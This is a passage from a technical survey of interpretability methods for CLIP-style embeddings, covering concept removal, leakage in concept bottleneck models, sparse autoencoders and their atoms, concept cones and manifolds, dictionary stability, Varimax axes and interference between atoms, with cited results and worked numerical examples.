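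Their results depend heavily on how they remove a concept. They compared three methods on car pictures, using a ResNet-18 classifier whose vectors they had mapped into CLIP's space, and searched for sets of at most two concepts whose removal changed the prediction. They found an average of 3.5 such sets per picture when they made the embedding perpendicular to the removed words, 10.4 when they deleted the words from a SpLiCE decomposition, and 258.6 when they used LEACE, which alters embeddings so that no linear probe can detect the concept. For another classifier, SpLiCE's reconstruction often changed the prediction before they had removed anything. Interventions are better evidence than weights alone, but there is no single well-defined way to remove a concept.

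### When concept scores carry class information

A concept bottleneck model predicts a class only from an image's concept scores, so a user should be able to see why the model chose a class and correct the prediction by changing a concept score. The explanation fails if the scores also carry other information about the class, a problem researchers call leakage.

CLIP's cosines make leakage easy. If β_j is the weight that a linear classifier gives to the score for word j, the class score is

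Σ_j β_j (t_j·v) = (Σ_j β_j t_j)·v

The right side is a linear probe on the original embedding. In a model with 512 dimensions, any 512 linearly independent word embeddings can reproduce every possible linear probe. In principle, a classifier could therefore use scores for a list of foods to classify cars as well as any linear probe. It would combine small differences between the scores that have little to do with food.

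Moayeri and colleagues built a bottleneck from text-to-concept scores that classified RIVAL10 with 93.8% accuracy, although the same kind of scores ranked attributes correctly in only about 80% of comparisons. Leakage may explain part of this gap, but a classifier can also legitimately combine many imperfect clues. The HyCoCLIP bottleneck models discussed earlier show clearer signs of leakage. With cosine scores, they were far less accurate when limited to ten active concepts per decision, so much of their accuracy evidently came from many scores that no one would read as an explanation.

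*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in two ways. The first is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than the concept's true value does. The second applies to pairs of concepts, and it is high when the prediction for one reveals more about the prediction for the other than the true values would. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 on the first measure and 0.012 on the second, while a probabilistic version scored 0.108 and 0.041. A design called ECBM scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction.

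The main remedies limit how much information the scores can carry. SpLiCE uses a penalty to limit the number of concepts per decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes replacing each score with a yes or no before predicting the class. This removes the small differences in score that a linear classifier could exploit, but it requires a reliable presence threshold for every concept. Enough yes-or-no answers can still leak information, since ten unrelated answers have 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of classes in ImageNet.

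## What do sparse autoencoders find in the embeddings?

SpLiCE describes an image with words from a preselected list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions from the embeddings, so it can pick out patterns that nobody has named in advance. Researchers usually interpret each direction by looking at the images and captions that activate it most.

### Learning a dictionary

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the embeddings of a finished CLIP-style model. For an embedding x, it first computes a list of activations,

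z = Π(Wx + b)

Training determines the matrix W and the vector b. The function Π sets most of the numbers to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum,

x̂ = Σ_i z_i d_i

Each d_i is an atom, a learned direction that stays the same for every input, and z_i measures how much of that atom the SAE uses. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. An SAE usually has several times as many atoms as the embedding has coordinates, but only a few are active for any one input.

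Dhimoïla and colleagues trained SAEs on a million embeddings of web images and captions, with eight times as many atoms as dimensions and a target of 20 active atoms per input. Their standard SAE accounted for 86% of the variation in the embeddings of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. An SAE can explain only the part of an embedding that it reconstructs, and the missing part affects classification. When the researchers replaced the original embeddings with reconstructions from a similar SAE, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60% to 35%. CLIP often separates labels by less than 0.01 in cosine similarity, so a small reconstruction error can change which label scores highest.

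### The region where an atom is active

The choice of Π determines the kind of region an atom marks out. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Atom i is then active wherever w_i·x + b_i > 0, where w_i is row i of W. On the unit sphere this region is a spherical cap, like the region of a linear probe, and the other atoms don't affect it. The cap is centred on w_i, the direction used to detect the atom, which can differ from d_i, the direction used to rebuild the embedding.

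A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so an atom's region depends on the other atoms, just as a label cell depends on the other labels. The regions are exactly label cells, with learned directions in place of label texts, if k = 1, b = 0, and the rows of W all have the same length. For larger k the regions overlap, but no point lies in more than k of them. BatchTopK pools this limit across a batch, so one input can have more active atoms than another.

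Matching pursuit, which Dhimoïla and colleagues used for their main results, selects atoms one at a time. It takes the atom that best matches the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. Suppose "dog", "puppy" and "grass" are atoms, and the earlier photograph has cosines of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4 with them. "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.9, and "grass" is perpendicular to both. A TopK SAE that detected atoms by these cosines and kept two would choose "dog" and "puppy". Matching pursuit also starts with "dog", but subtracting its contribution leaves 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.01 for "puppy" and 0.4 for "grass", so it chooses "grass" next. The photograph is therefore in the "puppy" region only for the TopK SAE.

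### Do images and texts share atoms?

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model of a different design. They scored each atom by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A score of 1 means only images activate the atom, and 0 means only texts do. In all four models, most atoms scored close to 0 or 1, and these atoms accounted for nearly all of the total activation.

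If images and texts rarely activate the same atoms, the similarity of a photograph and its caption has to come from pairs of different atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score,

B_ij = E[z_i z′_j] (d_i·d_j)

where z_i is the activation of atom i for an image, z′_j is the activation of atom j for its caption, and E is an average over matching pairs. The score is high when the two atoms are often active together and point in similar directions. For example, an image atom for surfboards had strong links to a group of text atoms for related descriptions.

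The bridge scores sum to the average dot product between reconstructed images and their reconstructed captions, so each score is one pair of atoms' contribution to that similarity. A large contribution doesn't necessarily help the model find the right caption, because two atoms that are active on nearly every input raise the similarity of mismatched images and captions just as much.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that many single-modality atoms have directions that barely distinguish images from texts. They attribute this to the selection step, which can make an atom respond to only one modality even when its direction represents something both share. Suppose a "dog" atom scores 0.25 for both dog photographs and captions about dogs. If an atom needs 0.20 to be among the strongest for the photographs but 0.30 for the captions, the "dog" atom will be active only for the photographs.

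Dhimoïla and colleagues suspected that standard SAEs were missing shared concepts. They assumed that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and texts, and added a penalty that favours similar activations for an image and its caption. The penalty's weight was about 0.0001. At weights above 0.001, some atoms became active on every input, which satisfies the penalty without representing anything useful.

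A toy example shows why both kinds of dictionary can fit the same data perfectly. A dog photograph is at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and its caption is at (0, 0.8, 0.6). One dictionary has an "image" atom, a "text" atom and a "dog" atom along the three axes, and uses two of them for each input. Another has one atom for dog photographs and one for dog captions, and uses only one for each input, so a tight limit on active atoms favours it. But with 100 concepts, each on its own axis, the second dictionary needs 200 atoms and the first needs 102, so a tight limit on the total number of atoms favours the first.

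The type of SAE also affects what it finds. For CLIP ViT-B/32, Dhimoïla and colleagues counted an atom as shared if each modality supplied at least 5% of its squared activation. They divided the total bridge score of pairs that include a shared atom by the total for pairs of single-modality atoms. A ratio above 1 means shared atoms account for most of the similarity between images and their captions.

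| SAE | 8 atoms per dimension, about 20 active | 64 atoms per dimension, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU (ReLU with a minimum activation) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the penalty | 4.23 | 2.69 |

With the smaller dictionary, the penalty raised the ratio more than tenfold. Since the penalty favours shared atoms, this increase is weak evidence that CLIP itself contains them. The larger BatchTopK SAE is better evidence because it reached the same ratio as the penalised SAE without a penalty. Allowing more active atoms may have made the shared solution easier to find, as in the toy example, though the dictionary also grew.

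Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the penalty on artificial data with known atoms and with cosines similar to CLIP's. They measured matching accuracy, which is how closely the activation patterns of the learned atoms match those of the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. When images and texts shared concepts, accuracy was 0.29 without the penalty and 0.52 with it. When each concept had different directions in the two modalities, accuracy was 0.83 without the penalty and 0.81 with it, so the penalty didn't create shared atoms where none existed.

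All these SAEs accounted for at least 99% of the variation, including the one that had found mostly wrong atoms, so good reconstruction can't settle the disagreement. The check shows that the penalty helps if concepts are shared, but it doesn't show whether CLIP's concepts are shared. A score of 0.52 is also far from perfect, even though the SAEs had the true numbers of atoms and active atoms, which no one knows for CLIP.

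### Removing single-modality atoms

In the penalised SAEs, most atoms were shared between modalities and had moderate activations, while a few single-modality atoms had very high ones. In one SAE, the strongest text-only atoms had an average pairwise cosine of 0.96 and were never active together, and about 46% of inputs activated one of them. If half the inputs were texts, nearly every text activated exactly one of these atoms. Together they act almost like a constant vector added to every text, which fits the earlier finding that image and text embeddings form two off-centre ellipsoids. Some of the strong single-modality atoms still had a recognisable theme, such as captions that read like news.

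Dhimoïla and colleagues then deleted all the single-modality atoms from the reconstructions and compared this with subtracting the average image embedding and the average text embedding. The table gives the share of images and captions whose partner ranked first in a batch of 256.

| Model and data | Full reconstruction | Without single-modality atoms | Averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, web pairs | 0.882 | 0.760 | 0.898 |
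| CLIP ViT-B/32, COCO | 0.534 | 0.430 | 0.551 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, web pairs | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, COCO | 0.678 | 0.633 | 0.667 |

Across six models, deleting the atoms lowered this share by an average of 0.026 on web pairs and 0.052 on COCO. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.7 percentage points. Dhimoïla and colleagues call the deletion harmless, which is roughly true for some models but not for CLIP ViT-B/32. In that model, the atoms classed as single-modality must contain some information that helps match images with captions.

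Deleting the single-modality atoms brought the two sets of embeddings much closer together. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on web pairs, a measure of how far one set would have to move to become the other fell from 0.679 to 0.355. Subtracting the averages instead kept retrieval intact, but the measure was 0.686, so the shapes of the two sets remained as different as before. This supports the claim that these atoms account for most of the gap, including the part that a shift can't remove.

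Shared atoms are also useful for editing. In one test, Dhimoïla and colleagues searched for clothes by adding the embedding of a requested change, such as a different colour, to the embedding of a photograph. With SigLIP 2, a simple distance test could distinguish the resulting vectors from embeddings of real photographs 99% of the time. When they added only the text's shared atoms, the test was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retrieval improved slightly, from 0.787 to 0.798. The shared part of a text can evidently move an embedding while keeping it near the region that images occupy.

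### A direction, a cone or a curved surface?

Researchers often treat each atom as one concept, with the atom's direction representing the concept and its activation measuring how strongly the concept is present. A single atom should then respond to every instance of the concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues found shared atoms that consistently responded to one colour, object or action in both images and texts. But they judged this from the examples that activated each atom most, which don't show how many weaker instances the atom missed.

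A concept might instead need several atoms. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) consider all the vectors that a dictionary can produce by adding its atoms with positive weights. These vectors form a cone, but not a round one like the narrow cones of image and text embeddings. For example, three atoms in three dimensions produce a cone that meets the sphere in a triangle with the atoms at its corners. If an SAE has found the parts of human concepts, a few of its atoms should add up to the direction that a supervised classifier learns for a labelled concept.

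Rocchi and colleagues tested this on three image encoders (ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2), but not on CLIP. They measured coverage, the share of the labelled directions' squared length that positive sums of atoms could reproduce. For ViT on ImageNet, a trained TopK SAE covered only 1.3%, while an untrained one with random atoms covered 91%. High coverage therefore doesn't show that the atoms are meaningful. Random directions spread out so widely that, with twice as many of them as dimensions, their positive sums have a 50% chance of reaching every point in the space.

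The trained SAE's activations accounted for 76% of the variation in the labelled concepts' scores, compared with 20% for the untrained SAE's. This shows that the activations contain information about human concepts. But because the predictions could use negative weights and any number of atoms, they give little support to the more specific claim that each concept is a sum of a few atoms. The type of SAE also matters. On a dataset of birds, a ReLU SAE covered 58% of the labelled directions for ViT, while a TopK SAE covered 19%.

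Some concepts vary continuously, such as colour, temperature or age. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose that such a concept occupies a curved surface with few dimensions, or manifold, and that an embedding is the sum of one point from each of several surfaces. An SAE could represent a surface in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of atoms is active across the whole surface, and their activations give the position on it.
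- Shattering: each atom covers its own piece of the surface, and atoms for different pieces are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many redundant atoms cover overlapping pieces.

If hues were arranged in a circle, as on a colour wheel, six atoms spaced 60 degrees apart, with only the closest one active, would reproduce an average of 91% of the points' squared length. This is a good reconstruction, but each atom covers only a range of hues, and none represents colour as a whole. Someone who looked at one atom alone might call it "green" without noticing the circle.

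Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Days of the week, years, colours and temperatures formed curved arrangements, and moving an internal vector from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. The SAEs needed far more atoms to reconstruct these arrangements than the arrangements had dimensions, which fits dilution better than capture. Individual atoms responded to limited ranges of years or to years ending in the same digit. In artificial data, capture was best with about four active atoms, and allowing more led to dilution.

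If atoms cover pieces of a surface, finding the whole concept means grouping them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to group nine atoms that belonged to three known concepts. Patterns of joint activation separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity between the atoms' directions failed to separate them. Atoms can belong to the same concept even if they are almost never active together, as with atoms for red and green, because a colour can't be both at once.

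The curved-surface view has the most direct support of the three, but none of that support comes from a CLIP-style model. CLIP could plausibly represent colours or sizes in a similar way. But many of its concepts, such as brands or animal species, don't vary along an obvious continuous scale, and a direction may describe these well.

### Do other training runs find the same atoms?

If atoms reflect the embedding model rather than the SAE training, SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, then paired the atoms of every two SAEs to maximize total similarity. The average similarity was only 0.16 across all atoms, but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. If those 512 matched equally well when all atoms were paired, the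 other 3,584 would have averaged only about 0.05.

When an SAE is retrained, common atoms return almost unchanged, but most rare ones don't. Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the mix of training data from five images per text to five texts per image, and similar strong atoms appeared each time. Unstable atoms can still be meaningful, since some clearly responded to yaks or to Valentine's Day hearts. A rare concept adds little to the total reconstruction error, so training does little to make the SAE represent it the same way each time. This seriously limits the use of SAEs for discovering unusual concepts.

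Curved surfaces could also cause instability. Rotating all six colour atoms by 30 degrees puts each new atom midway between two old ones, but the new dictionary reconstructs the circle equally well. Neither set of atoms is more correct, and the circle is the same in both cases.

The training method also affects how stable an SAE's dictionary is from run to run. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the average distance between dictionaries from different runs on CLIP, where lower is more stable, and got 0.07 for ReLU SAEs and 0.31 for TopK SAEs. Adding their penalty to a matching pursuit SAE raised the distance from 0.15 to 0.22, making it less stable on CLIP, although the penalty had improved its recovery of shared atoms in artificial data.

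Atoms with similar directions may still respond to different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared atoms by their effects on the encoder's output. Li trained SAEs on the image-patch vectors inside DINOv2 and SigLIP, removed one atom's contribution, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching atom from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

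Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random atoms, so the successes aren't due to chance. But in at least one setting, most atoms had no counterpart with the same effect.

Li's formula for comparing two atoms' contributions where the SAE was trained shows how similar directions can mislead. The squared difference, relative to the first contribution, is

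1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two atoms, ρ is the cosine between their activations across the inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. For two equally strong atoms with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, the difference is 0.48, almost twice Li's limit of 0.25. These results are for patches inside the encoder, so the shares may differ for the final embeddings that CLIP-style models compare with text.

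### Do the embeddings have preferred axes?

Stable atoms are only possible if the embeddings favour some directions over others. In a perfectly round cloud of points, every set of axes describes the data equally well, so any particular set would reflect the method rather than the data. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for favoured directions. The test first whitens the embeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, so that a stretched shape doesn't count as structure.

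One of their two measures uses Varimax, a method that rotates the axes to make each coordinate large for a few images and close to zero for the rest. It chooses axes that give the coordinates high fourth powers. Suppose four images lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The fourth powers of each image's coordinates add up to 1. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, every coordinate becomes about 0.71 in size and the sum drops to 0.5, so Varimax keeps the original axes. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the sum averages 0.75 however the axes are turned, so no axes are better than any others.

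Zhao and colleagues compared the vectors of ImageNet pictures with copies in which they had rotated each vector at random, and the originals had far more structure. As a control, they passed pictures of random noise through CLIP, and the results were consistent with no preferred axes (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 for the two measures).

CLIP's embeddings of real pictures therefore have preferred directions. The test doesn't show that these directions correspond to concepts, or that the atoms of any particular SAE lie along them. It also applies to the space as a whole, so it doesn't show that every part of the space has preferred directions. For example, if hues formed an even circle in one plane, there would be no preferred axes within that plane, even if the rest of the space had them.

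Zhao and colleagues also use Varimax to find concepts directly. They prove that it recovers the true axes, apart from their order and sign, if the concepts' strengths are independent and each is usually near its average but occasionally extreme. Independence is a strong assumption for photographs, in which laptops often appear with tables. The axes are also perpendicular, so there can be at most as many as the embedding has dimensions, whereas an SAE can have thousands of atoms.

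The axes can still be useful. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and CLIP often misclassifies the exceptions. Zhao and colleagues described the embeddings with 50 axes and removed those related to the background. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 axes gave only 39.0%, so almost all of the gain came from removing the background axes. On a dataset of celebrities' faces, the same approach raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by less than one percentage point.

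### When overlapping atoms are active together

An SAE with more atoms than dimensions can't make them all perpendicular, so some must overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both atoms are active. They define the interference between atoms i and j as

I_ij = (d_i·d_j) × P(both active) × E[z_i z_j | both active]

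Interference is the bridge score with both atoms taken from the same input. If "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.9 but are never active together, their interference is zero. If "dog" and "grass" have a cosine of 0.1, are active together on 5% of inputs, and the product of their activations on those inputs averages 0.2, their interference is 0.001. Positive interference makes reconstructions longer and negative interference makes them shorter, but neither is necessarily harmful.

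Costa and Tolooshams measured interference mainly in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the overall overlap between atoms increased while interference fell from its peak, because training mostly separated atoms that were often active together. Interference remained large when W could differ freely from the atoms, as it can in most SAEs. Positive and negative interference together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstructions' average squared length, or 15–25% after they partly cancelled.

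If interference is similar in CLIP, removing one atom often won't remove its concept. Suppose an image activates "dog" at 0.4 and "pet" at 0.3, and the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The reconstruction's component along "dog" is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Deleting the "dog" atom still leaves the 0.15 contributed by "pet".
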